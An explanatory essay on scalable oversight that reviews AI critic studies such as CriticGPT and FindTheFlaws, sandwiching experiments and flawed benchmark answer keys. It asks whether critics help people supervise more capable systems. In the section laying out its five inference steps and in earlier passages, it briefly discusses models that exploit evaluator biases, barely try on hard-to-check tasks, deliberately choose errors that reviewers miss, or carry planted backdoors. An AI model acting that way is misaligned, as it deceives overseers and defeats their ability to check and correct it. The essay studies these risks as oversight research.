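# What beating human critics on checkable tasks implies for overseeing superhuman systems

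## The question and the steps between the results and the hope

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to help people judge and correct AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. One of its simplest tools is the critic, a language model that reads a task and an answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. In comparisons made mostly on short pieces of code, critics now find more known errors than paid reviewers do. If critics can make people better judges, people with critics may be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Getting from the result to that hope takes several steps, and some have much better evidence than others.

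### Why human raters stop being enough

The problem starts with the standard method for training chat assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Jan Leike, who then co-led a safety team at OpenAI, explained in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people look at several samples from the model and say which they prefer, and their choices become the training signal. Usually, the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer, and then adjusts the assistant until its answers score highly with the reward model.

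A rater in this scheme only has to recognise a good answer, not write one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that RLHF takes advantage of this, since judging an output is typically faster and easier than producing an ideal one. But the scheme can't teach qualities that raters fail to recognise, because once answers are hard enough that raters confuse good ones with bad, the reward model learns the same mistakes.

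Systematic mistakes by raters are worse than random ones, which would do limited harm because they tend to average out over many comparisons. If raters consistently prefer a confident tone, training pushes the model towards confidence. If they never try a program on an empty input, training lets through programs that break on empty inputs. More training makes these problems worse. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worry that this could lead to a model whose solutions look good to the evaluator but contain flaws that exploit the evaluator's biases.

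These problems can arise without a superhuman system. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) discusses "vibe coding", where someone describes the software they want in ordinary language and a model builds it. That person often cannot fully specify what they want, and lacks the attention or expertise to check the result. There are also hints that models do worst on the tasks that are hardest to check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) wrote that models barely seem to try on very hard-to-check tasks, mostly conceptual and writing work that no program can score. This is one researcher's impression, not a measurement, but it is roughly what we would expect if training mainly improves work that somebody can check.

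The difficulty of supervising AI becomes general when systems are well beyond human ability. OpenAI acknowledged this when it launched Leike's team in 2023, writing that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, 2023).

### Where critics come in

The idea behind critics predates the critics themselves. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The process starts with tasks that people can judge unaided and that help with judging other work, such as pointing out flaws. People's judgements are used to train a model $A_1$ on these tasks. People then judge harder work with help from $A_1$, and these assisted judgements are used to train $A_2$. In general, $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate while the user trains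 $A_k$. People always give the verdict, and the models are meant to extend the range of work on which a human verdict is worth having.

This rests on Leike and colleagues' stated assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. "Easier" could mean less labour or fewer insights, or something like the notions of difficulty in computational complexity theory. They say the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "yes" is about as hard as answering the question. They think it holds if the user also demands an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. They also caution that success is not guaranteed and that nobody should mistake the proposal for a plan that will deliver alignment if carried out.

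Critique is a natural first assisting task. A reviewer has to search the whole program to find a bug, but only has to look in one place to confirm a bug that somebody has already pointed out. Saunders and colleagues build on this difference. They also favor critiques over other kinds of help because a critic can point out the very flaws that a careless evaluator would have rewarded.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. It takes a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each. In one example, the question asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". The answer, which another model wrote, works out the file's full path and tests whether it begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted the line and objected that a symbolic link (a file that points to another location)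 or a directory with a similar name could defeat the test. Many readers would never have thought of a directory named "/safedir-old", but most of them can see that the objection is right once they have read it.

That is one round of help. McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they do not know when a further step becomes appropriate or whether critique can be used effectively for it.

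### How to score a critic, and why on code

To claim that a critic is good at finding errors, researchers have to know which errors were there. They score a critique or verdict against an answer key, which is the known truth, such as a suite of tests that a correct program must pass. They can also make their own key by planting a bug. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to edit a model's answer so that it contained a subtle bug, and to write an explanation of the bug as if they had caught it in review. They did this because critiques are hard to score without a key. Style sways raters who compare two free-form critiques, and raters may struggle to validate obscure claims or fail to notice important problems that a critique left out. Many unedited answers also contain no severe error.

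Two numbers then describe the critic:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{real errors that the critic reports}}{\text{all real errors in the work}}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{reports that are real errors}}{\text{all reports}}$$

If a program has ten bugs and a critic makes eight comments, six of which identify different real bugs, its recall is 60% and its precision 75%. Either number is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A critic that objects to every line will miss very few bugs, but many of its objections will be wrong and people won't want to read them. The "/safedir" critique shows a mild form of this problem. McAleese and colleagues note that CriticGPT caught the security flaw but overstated how serious the answer's other issues were.

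Precision and recall also depend on the answer key to different degrees. A patient expert can estimate precision without a key by checking each comment. Recall needs the key because its denominator includes the errors that nobody reported.

Tasks differ in whether they can have an answer key. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that it credits to Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria on which experts agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks correctly. They can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though nobody can easily specify what makes an answer correct. The trouble is with hard-to-supervise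 fuzzy tasks, the paper's term for tasks that lack clear criteria and that people also systematically misjudge.

For the evidence on critics a slightly different category matters, the checkable task: one for which an answer key exists or for which somebody can recover one at reasonable cost. Crisp tasks are the obvious candidates, and code is the favourite among them. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for choosing it:

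- Evaluation is "crisp", which makes it somewhat easier to tell whether the problems in a critique are real and important.
- Less buggy code has practical value already, since people use language models heavily for programming and insecure code can compromise systems in use.
- OpenAI's main plan for alignment was to build an AI research assistant and have it do large amounts of alignment research, much of which would be programming.

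These are good reasons, but the first is in tension with the last. Crispness makes the measurements trustworthy, but it also makes code an unusually favorable place to measure. Research includes less crisp work too. Bowkis and colleagues list writing the code for an experiment among their crisp tasks and drawing conclusions from a paper among their fuzzy ones. A critic could be excellent at checking experiment code and still be no help in drawing conclusions from a paper.

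### The five steps

Written out, the inference from present results to the supervision of superhuman systems runs as follows.

1. Critics find more known errors than the people whom researchers tested.
2. Their critiques lead people to better verdicts.
3. This persists when the work comes from a system more capable than its judge.
4. It persists where nobody holds an answer key.
5. It persists when developers train the producing system against the check, or when that system works against it.

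Any of these can fail even if the ones before it hold.

A person stands between step 1 and step 2, and may dismiss a correct objection or believe a false one. Step 2 therefore depends on verdict accuracy, which is how often a judge decides correctly whether an answer is right or which of two answers is better. A critic with high recall and poor precision could leave verdict accuracy flat or even lower it. Better verdicts must then lead to better training. The ideal test would train one assistant with critic-assisted raters and another with unassisted raters, and compare the two. McAleese and colleagues found this too expensive, so they assume that catching more bugs yields better training data. They note that this might be false because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones.

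Step 3 is about the capability gap, meaning how much stronger the producing system is than the person or model that judges it. This step can be partly tested before superhuman systems exist. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a kind of experiment called sandwiching from an earlier proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model on a subject they do not know, using whatever AI help the experiment is meant to test, and experts score the outcome. In the paper's example, people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. The gap between the non-experts and the model is real, and clinicians know the correct answers.

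Step 4 removes the clinicians. The total number of flaws is then unknown, so recall can't be calculated, and a reviewer who receives a dozen sound objections can't tell whether they cover all the flaws or half of them. Planting errors helps only as far as the planted errors resemble the ones the system makes by itself, and if people systematically misjudge the task, it is hard to see who would know how to plant the right ones.

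In steps 1 to 4 the errors can be accidents, but step 5 drops that assumption. If developers reward a system for work in which the critic and the human find no fault, training removes the errors they catch and leaves the ones they miss. A system with its own aims could also deliberately choose errors they would miss. Leike (2022) gives an example that counts against his own position in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Someone who controls only the randomness during a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness for later use. A human evaluator who has never heard of this will miss the flaw when reading the malicious training code.

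The conditions in steps 3, 4 and 5 would also arrive together. An experimenter can keep the answer key while widening the capability gap or having a system try to get past the check. Overseeing a superhuman system doing open-ended research could mean a wide gap, no answer key and a system under pressure to get past the reviewer, all at once.

### Two ways to read the same results

On the optimistic reading, critics are an early success and should become more useful. McAleese and colleagues argue that models and the critics made from them will keep improving while human intelligence will not, so people will need this kind of help more as it gets better. Leike wrote in 2022 that the first critique experiments had made him much more hopeful about recursive reward modelling, because helping human evaluators was easier than he had expected.

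A sceptic would accept the results but deny that they extend very far. The studies test the first steps on the tasks where those steps are most likely to work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that recursive reward modelling may not work at all for the fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks in alignment research.

The optimists accept a good part of this, which narrows the disagreement. By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic than ever, but in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he still described current work as "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what the models produce. He also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team had aimed its scalable oversight research at them for a good part of 2025. He remains hopeful because his plan requires less of oversight than the full five steps. He thinks oversight has to work well enough to supervise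 a model about as good as people at alignment research, and that model would then work on aligning its superhuman successors.

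## Comparisons on work with planted or already known errors

The CriticGPT study, which McAleese and colleagues published in June 2024, is the most direct test of the first step. Its models are now several generations old, and OpenAI later wrote that it had designed CriticGPT for simpler tasks and that the critic wasn't suitable for deployment. But in the study, paid reviewers and model critics examined the same programs, with bugs the experimenters already knew about, and the details show what such a comparison can and can't measure.

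### How the study made its bugs

The programs came from OpenAI's own RLHF data. McAleese and colleagues kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and took the largest block of code from each. A contractor then planted a bug in the code. In one illustration, the task is to make a list of $n$ lists, and ChatGPT's answer builds $n$ separate empty lists. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`. This looks equivalent and prints the same result, but it makes $n$ references to a single list, so anything a user adds to the first list appears in all of them.

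Contractors could test their bugs on a critic. The researchers asked them to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, and to plant a trickier one if it caught the bug all three times. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both themselves and the critics.

A bug can pass this test even if the critic often finds it. If a critic finds a certain bug half the time and its attempts are independent, it will miss the bug at least once in three attempts with probability $1-0.5^3$, or about 88%. Even a bug that it finds 80% of the time will pass about half the time. So the rule mostly removed bugs that the critic nearly always caught, and left many that it could catch.

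The contractor who had planted the bug then ranked three model-written critiques of the altered program alongside their own description of it. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF, much as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

### The reviewers, the raters and the scores

The human critics came from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per critique and could run the code and consult manuals. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time, typically because the task was broken or not in English. These conditions seem fairly generous for short programs. The answers in the training data averaged between 300 and 400 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), or roughly a screenful of code.

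Contractors from the same pool judged the critiques, but none rated their own. They saw the description of the known bug and four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written the critiques. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it pointed out the known bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up problem, and how good it was overall. The researchers then compared scores within each set of four, because people rate more consistently within a comparison than across tasks.

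To summarise many such comparisons, McAleese and colleagues use Elo scores, which come from chess. Each source of critiques, human or model, gets a rating $R$, and the difference between two ratings gives the estimated chance that a rater will prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

If $A$ leads by 200 points, the power of ten is $10^{-0.5}$, or about 0.316, and the formula gives $1/1.316$, or about 76%. Equal ratings give 50%. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

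On planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, even though ChatGPT had no special training as a critic and was only prompted to act as one.

The second test used bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and that a contractor had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these bugs to human ones 62.8% of the time. Under the formula, that rate corresponds to a lead of about 90 points, compared with about 240 for the 80% rate in the first test.

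That 62.8% is easy to confuse with the 62.7% of the time that raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT on the same bugs. Both round to 63%. The paper's abstract gives 63% for the comparison with human critics, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the blog post that announced the work, gives 63% for the comparison with ChatGPT.

### Planted bugs and natural ones

The lead shrank partly because of how the researchers picked the natural bugs. Each one was in the set because a person had noticed it, given the answer a low score and described a clear problem. McAleese and colleagues found that these bugs were easier to catch than the planted ones and less severe. Human reviewers should do relatively well on bugs that a human reviewer has already found.

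Most of CriticGPT's training data also contained planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues report that the version without the search procedure they added later learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among those bugs. So some of CriticGPT's success on planted bugs reflects how closely the test resembled its training. The resemblance can't explain all of that success, since ChatGPT also beat the contractors without that training.

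If anything, the way the researchers selected bugs handicapped the critics in both tests. People could catch the natural bugs, and the planted ones were mostly bugs that some critic had missed at least once. The critics still won both times, so it is fairly safe to say that they found more known bugs in short programs than these contractors did.

Neither the natural set nor the planted set samples the errors that matter most for oversight, which are mistakes that a model makes by itself and that people overlook. The natural set excludes them because it contains only errors that people caught. The planted set includes bugs that people overlook, but contractors invented them all, so it is limited to what contractors could think of. McAleese and colleagues call the difference between planted and natural errors a key issue and suggest training models to plant more realistic bugs.

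They also did not study bugs spread over many lines of a program, which may be hard to locate or explain. OpenAI lists this as a limitation too, along with the possibility that some work is so complex that even an expert with a critic could not evaluate it correctly.

### Why the people did worse

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and give three reasons for the shortfall, in order of importance. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. And some of the planted bugs were hard to spot.

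The first reason has at least as much to do with effort as with ability. Throughout the project, the researchers found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. A reviewer who writes one careful comment is less likely to catch the planted bug than a model that lists four possible problems, even if both understand the program equally well.

The models listed more problems than the human critics, but their critiques also contained nitpicks and invented problems much more often. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues still describe its absolute rate as quite high. OpenAI adds that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading the invented problems.

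The researchers could even choose how talkative the critic was. Their search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques for each program and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number that the experimenter sets. A larger $\lambda$ selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false claims. The version behind the main results highlighted about four passages on average. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would be best for people who label training data.

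The comparison counted bugs found, even though the contractors were more cautious and wrote fewer comments than the critics. A fairer version might have asked every contractor for at least four comments, or compared people and critics at the same rate of false findings. I think either change would probably have narrowed the gap, but it is hard to guess by how much.

The second reason, missing knowledge, also affects anyone who reads the critiques. In one of the paper's samples, CriticGPT reviews a short, human-written encryption program. It objects that the program imports its library under a name that could clash with an outdated, insecure library, and that it ignores a tag meant to show whether anyone has altered the message. The caption notes that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but does not identify which. Both objections sound like ones a security expert might raise,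 and a reader who doesn't know the library has little basis for judging them.

McAleese and colleagues write that some people could surely outperform the models, and that the contractors the models beat are a representative sample of those who did this work for OpenAI. That is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to give its raters a critic, but it is a poor guide to the limits of human review, since nobody brought in specialists in the relevant libraries or had several people review each program together.

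The study also had some contractors edit critiques that CriticGPT had already written. Raters preferred these edited critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time on natural bugs. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false findings. The contractors often deleted comments or left them unchanged, but they added new ones less often. So they contributed mainly by removing CriticGPT's false claims, and only occasionally by finding something it had missed.

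### What a planted bug makes measurable

When McAleese and colleagues had two contractors compare the same pairs of critiques, the contractors often disagreed about overall quality. Agreement was particularly low on badly rated answers taken straight from ChatGPT's training data, and improved significantly when the program contained a planted bug and the raters had a description of it. They agreed most on whether a critique had pointed out that bug.

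The researchers also tried training critics only on comparisons of unaltered programs, and those critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. They suspect that the raters' disagreements produced a worse reward model. GPT-4 did the scoring automatically, so this result is weaker evidence than the main comparisons, but it is consistent with the other results.

The planted bug therefore gives raters one clear question to agree on. It doesn't tell them what else is wrong with the program. Take an example with invented numbers. Experimenters plant one bug in each of 100 programs. A critic writes 400 comments, and 80 of these correctly describe a planted bug. Its recall on the planted bugs is

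$$\frac{80}{100}=80\%$$

The critic's precision can't be calculated from the answer key alone, because the other 320 of its 400 comments are about things the key doesn't list. Some of these comments may be false, but a model wrote the original programs and probably made mistakes that nobody has listed. If none of the 320 comments is right, precision is $80/400$, or 20%. If 120 of them describe real bugs, it is $200/400$, or 50%. If all of them do, it is 100%.

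Experts could measure the critic's precision by checking each of the 320 comments, but that wouldn't give its recall over all the bugs. Suppose they confirm 120 of the extra comments, each about a different bug, so the critic has found 200 real bugs. Its recall is 80% if the programs contain 250 bugs in total, but only 20% if they contain 1,000.

An incomplete answer key becomes a bigger problem as critics improve. A stronger critic will probably find more of the unlisted bugs, and it will look less precise if every unlisted finding is counted as a false alarm.

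McAleese and colleagues avoided that mistake by asking raters to judge whether each critique contained a fake problem. But the raters came from the same pool as the reviewers, who had sometimes lacked the knowledge to find the bugs, and they agreed less on the other questions than on whether a critique included the planted bug. Raters had an answer key for judging recall, but they had to rely on their own knowledge to recognise false findings. A rater might mistake an obscure but correct objection for a fake problem, or believe a fake problem that sounded plausible.

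### The test beyond code

The study includes one test on general assistant work, most of which was not code. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless." Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

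The 24% is a share of answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. The raters in the first group also had a critique to read, so the comparison can't show how much of the fourfold difference came from the critique helping people find hidden errors and how much from the difference in answers.

As an invented example, suppose an unaided second rater would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, which is the 6%. The critic flags 250 answers, including all 60. A second rater who never saw a critique would then mark down $60/250$ of the flagged answers, which is exactly 24%. Here the critic is very good at choosing which answers to recheck, but its written criticism adds nothing.

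Alternatively, the critic might flag 250 answers at random. An unaided rater would mark down 15 of those anyway. If the critiques lead raters to mark down 45 more, the result is again 24%. Those 45 answers might contain real errors that people would otherwise have missed, or the raters might have believed wrong objections. Nobody had an answer key for these tasks, so the study can't show which happened.

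A third group with flagged answers but no critiques would have separated the effect of choosing answers from the effect of criticising them. An independent expert check would still have been needed to find out whether the raters were right.

The result gives some reason to think that a critic trained on code can be useful on other tasks. McAleese and colleagues also found that sending people the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of invented problems. Both findings support using a critic to decide where people should spend their time. But in about three quarters of the flagged cases, the contractor did not report a problem that substantially lowered the rating, so much of that time would go to answers that people consider fine or nearly fine.

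### Errors that experts have marked

A better test outside code requires work in which experts have already identified the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects such work in medicine, mathematics, science, law, coding and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on formal logic. Each item contains a question and a long solution, and experts have either confirmed the solution or marked its errors.

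Eight models from 2024 and 2025 attempted two tasks. The first was to decide whether a solution, or a single sentence of it, was correct or flawed. The second was to identify the error that the experts had found in the flawed ones. Human experts who had not seen the annotations did the same tasks on some of the material. Each row of the table gives the best model's result. Results for the first task are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

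| Material | Correct or flawed: best model | Correct or flawed: experts | Finds the marked error: best model | Finds the marked error: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| US contract and evidence law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a Python program is correct | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
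| Such arguments, with the right conclusion but faulty reasons | not tested | not tested | 40% | 26% |

On this evidence, models' advantage extends beyond short programs but is uneven. The largest gap is on the medical exam questions, where models made the errors on their own. But the human result there comes from a single clinician, while several clinicians contributed to the answer key, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a group might have done better. In surgery, where the baseline is a majority vote of three clinicians, people and the best model perform about equally well. The material also differs, so the number of clinicians may not fully explain why the gap is smaller, but the comparison suggests that "human performance" depends a lot on how many humans take part.

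The law results come from only 40 solutions and have wide margins of error. In Lojban, only OpenAI's o3 kept up with the human expert, and the other models did significantly worse. Picking the best of eight models for each row also slightly overstates the models' performance, because a user would have to choose one in advance. But stronger models now exist and would probably score higher.

The last row of the table is perhaps the most relevant to oversight. Recchia and colleagues selected arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but give faulty reasons. The best model found the marked fault 40% of the time, and the human experts 26%. A common failure for both models and people was missing subtle errors in arguments that reached the right answer. Someone who mainly checks conclusions will not notice these errors. But the experts also agreed little with each other on these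 arguments, so some of the low scores may come from uncertainty about what the fault is.

The science and mathematics problems show the same uncertainty. Recchia and colleagues had no human baseline for them, so they gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to name the first error. Its answer matched the solution author's 79% of the time in science and 91% in mathematics. These figures don't measure how well people would do, but they suggest that even with the correct solution at hand, it isn't always clear where a flawed argument first goes wrong. Without the correct solution, the best model scored 69% in science and 87% in mathematics.

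A Claude model judged whether each description of an error matched the expert's, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this may favour certain styles of explanation. If so, some of the models' lead in naming errors could come from how they phrase their explanations.

### When the answer key is wrong

The answer keys so far have been incomplete or a little vague, but a key can also be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to real software projects and must pass a set of tests. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

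Some of the tests rejected working programs because they checked for details that weren't in the instructions. Others checked too little of the requested feature and passed incomplete programs. Both faults would distort the score of a critic measured against these tests. A critic that finds nothing wrong with a wrongly rejected program appears to have missed an error, and one that correctly objects to a wrongly accepted program appears to have raised a false alarm.

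In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark. OpenAI had audited the problems that models often failed in the older benchmark, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. After the July audit, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

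The July audit also allows a comparison between people and model-based reviewers. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. In parallel, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 to be broken. The engineers reported tests that covered too little in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents and researcher reported them in 4.1%.

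Here people reported more faults than the agent-based process did, the reverse of the CriticGPT result. The comparison isn't clean, because a human also made the final decision on the agents' side, and the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own view. There is also no further answer key to show whether the engineers' extra findings were right. Both groups looked only at tasks that the filter had picked out, so both counts omit any faults in the other 445.

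Mathematics benchmarks can contain errors too, even after expert review. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and other mathematicians reviewed. When it came out, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

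In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It had corrected 135 and removed 12, which implies a total of 350.

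The 5% and the 42% are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark grew after its launch and the reviewers may have applied different standards. But these differences are very unlikely to explain such a large gap. More likely, expert reviewers had missed most of the errors, and reviewers with AI help found many of them. This is encouraging for the first step of the inference, since these were real errors in very difficult work. But we can't calculate the AI's recall from these figures, because nobody knows how many errors remain.

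It also shows how a good critic can score worse for being right. Before June 2026, a critic that rejected one of the mistaken answers would have scored lower than one that accepted it. Planted bugs mostly avoid this problem, because the person who plants a bug knows what they broke. With other answer keys, someone has to check the cases where the critic and the key disagree and work out which is wrong. This is possible as long as people can recognise a correct objection when they read it.

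## Experiments on whether people reach the right verdict

In the comparisons so far, a critic did well if it named the known error. A supervisor needs to judge the work correctly, and a critique helps only if they can tell its true findings from its false ones. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could mislead people into making mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and a reader rejects an answer only after believing an objection to it. Let $r$ be the chance that the critic makes a true objection to a flawed answer, and $f$ the chance that it makes a false objection to a sound one. Let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that the reader believes a true and a false objection. Then

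$$\text{verdict accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,ra+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-fb)$$

With a critic at $r=0.9$ and $f=0.6$, a reader who believes every objection reaches the right verdict 65% of the time. A reader who believes 90% of the true objections and 20% of the false ones reaches it 84.5% of the time. If the critic instead catches every flaw but also objects to 80% of sound answers, the selective reader's accuracy rises to 87%, while the credulous reader's falls to 60%.

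Real readers also have their own opinions, and a false objection to a flawed answer can lead to the right verdict by luck. But the model shows why recall can't establish whether people reach the right verdict, and why experiments have to score the verdict itself.

### Choosing between two solutions

McAleese and colleagues ran one such experiment and reported it in an appendix. They took hard problems like those in programming competitions, with a test suite as the answer key, and sampled ChatGPT many times to collect pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors from the same pool as before had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution and could not run any code. An early critic model of about GPT-4's size wrote a critique of each solution.

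The critiques did not help significantly, and the small improvement in the results could easily be noise. But the task left plenty of room for help, since people's accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in computing caused this result. Suppose the model solves a certain problem once in 100 attempts. The experimenters can run 100 attempts to get one passing solution, but the critic gets only one attempt to find what is wrong with a failing one, which is hard for a critic built from a similar model. The researchers did not seriously test giving the critic more computing too, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. They expected the same setup to show a benefit once critics became capable enough.

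People also worked under harder conditions than in the main study, where contractors could run programs and typically took 50 minutes. Choosing between two solutions requires more than finding a fault, because if the critic objects to both, the reader has to work out which objection is fatal. The result is consistent with the critics' success at finding planted bugs, but it shows that this success need not carry over to verdicts on harder work.

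### Non-experts who can question a model

In sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021, the knowledge gap between the judge and the model is larger. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* describes the measure of success as how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. Human judges answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model they knew was unreliable. The questions and answer keys came from MMLU, a benchmark of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a benchmark of long-text comprehension. On both, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. The experiment used no special critic, but participants reported that cross-examining the model had helped.

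Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found the MMLU result less encouraging. Participants who exchanged more than one turn with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly, both in the original data and in a replication. Hard questions may partly explain the long conversations, so this doesn't prove that cross-examination did harm. But the pattern fits a much simpler strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

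That strategy can beat both partners without anyone evaluating anything. As an invented example, suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives an expected score of 55%. A model gets 65% right, and is no better or worse on the questions the person knows. If the person answers what they know and copies the model on everything else, the expected score is

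$$0.40+0.60\times0.65=0.79$$

The gain of 14 points over the model comes entirely from things the person knew and the model didn't. There will be fewer such things with a stronger model, and the gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. Recchia and colleagues make the same point about scale. They also concede that their explanation does not cover the QuALITY result, where people and models may have contributed different skills.

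In a more recent sandwiching experiment, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* used models in place of most of the people. DeepSeek-R1 played a non-expert who wanted a website, and another model scored the resulting requirements document against a hidden description of what that user wanted. GPT-5's documents met 67% of the hidden requirements when the system first asked the user a series of small, mostly multiple-choice questions, revising its planned questions as the user's preferences emerged. They met 50% after an ordinary conversation and 48% when a coding tool worked from the initial request alone. With the Claude and Gemini models, ordinary conversation did slightly or clearly worse than the coding tool. The form of the interaction therefore seems to matter a great deal. But this tests whether a user can convey what they want, which is a different problem from judging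 whether an answer is right, and simulated users may not make the mistakes people make.

### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then designed two experiments in which people would have little knowledge to contribute. Human judges assessed questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the model got 75% of them right. In the first experiment, the answer key came from textbook material and a Lojban grammar checker. In the second, experts prepared and verified the questions. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always.

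In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. They received advice on questioning it, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%, a statistically significant difference.

The reported figures roughly account for those four points. The model had answered 192 of the 768 questions wrongly, one per participant, and participants corrected 72 of these mistakes. Their overall accuracy of 71% means about 545 right answers, so they must have got about 473 of the other 576 questions right and about 100 wrong, though the model had answered all 576 correctly.

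Not all 72 corrections reflect good judgement, either. In 20 cases the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 40 cases people benefited from questioning the model, by catching it in a contradiction or piecing together the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this will keep working, because contradictions would be harder to find in a model that has consistent false beliefs or deceives competently.

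Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This made them less inclined to follow the model, and they were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. The improvement on the model's mistakes came from an analysis the researchers had not planned, so it is promising but needs another test.

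The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, participants stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, updated their probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final probability. One group also received a list of questions that GPT-4 wrote to help people check its answer.

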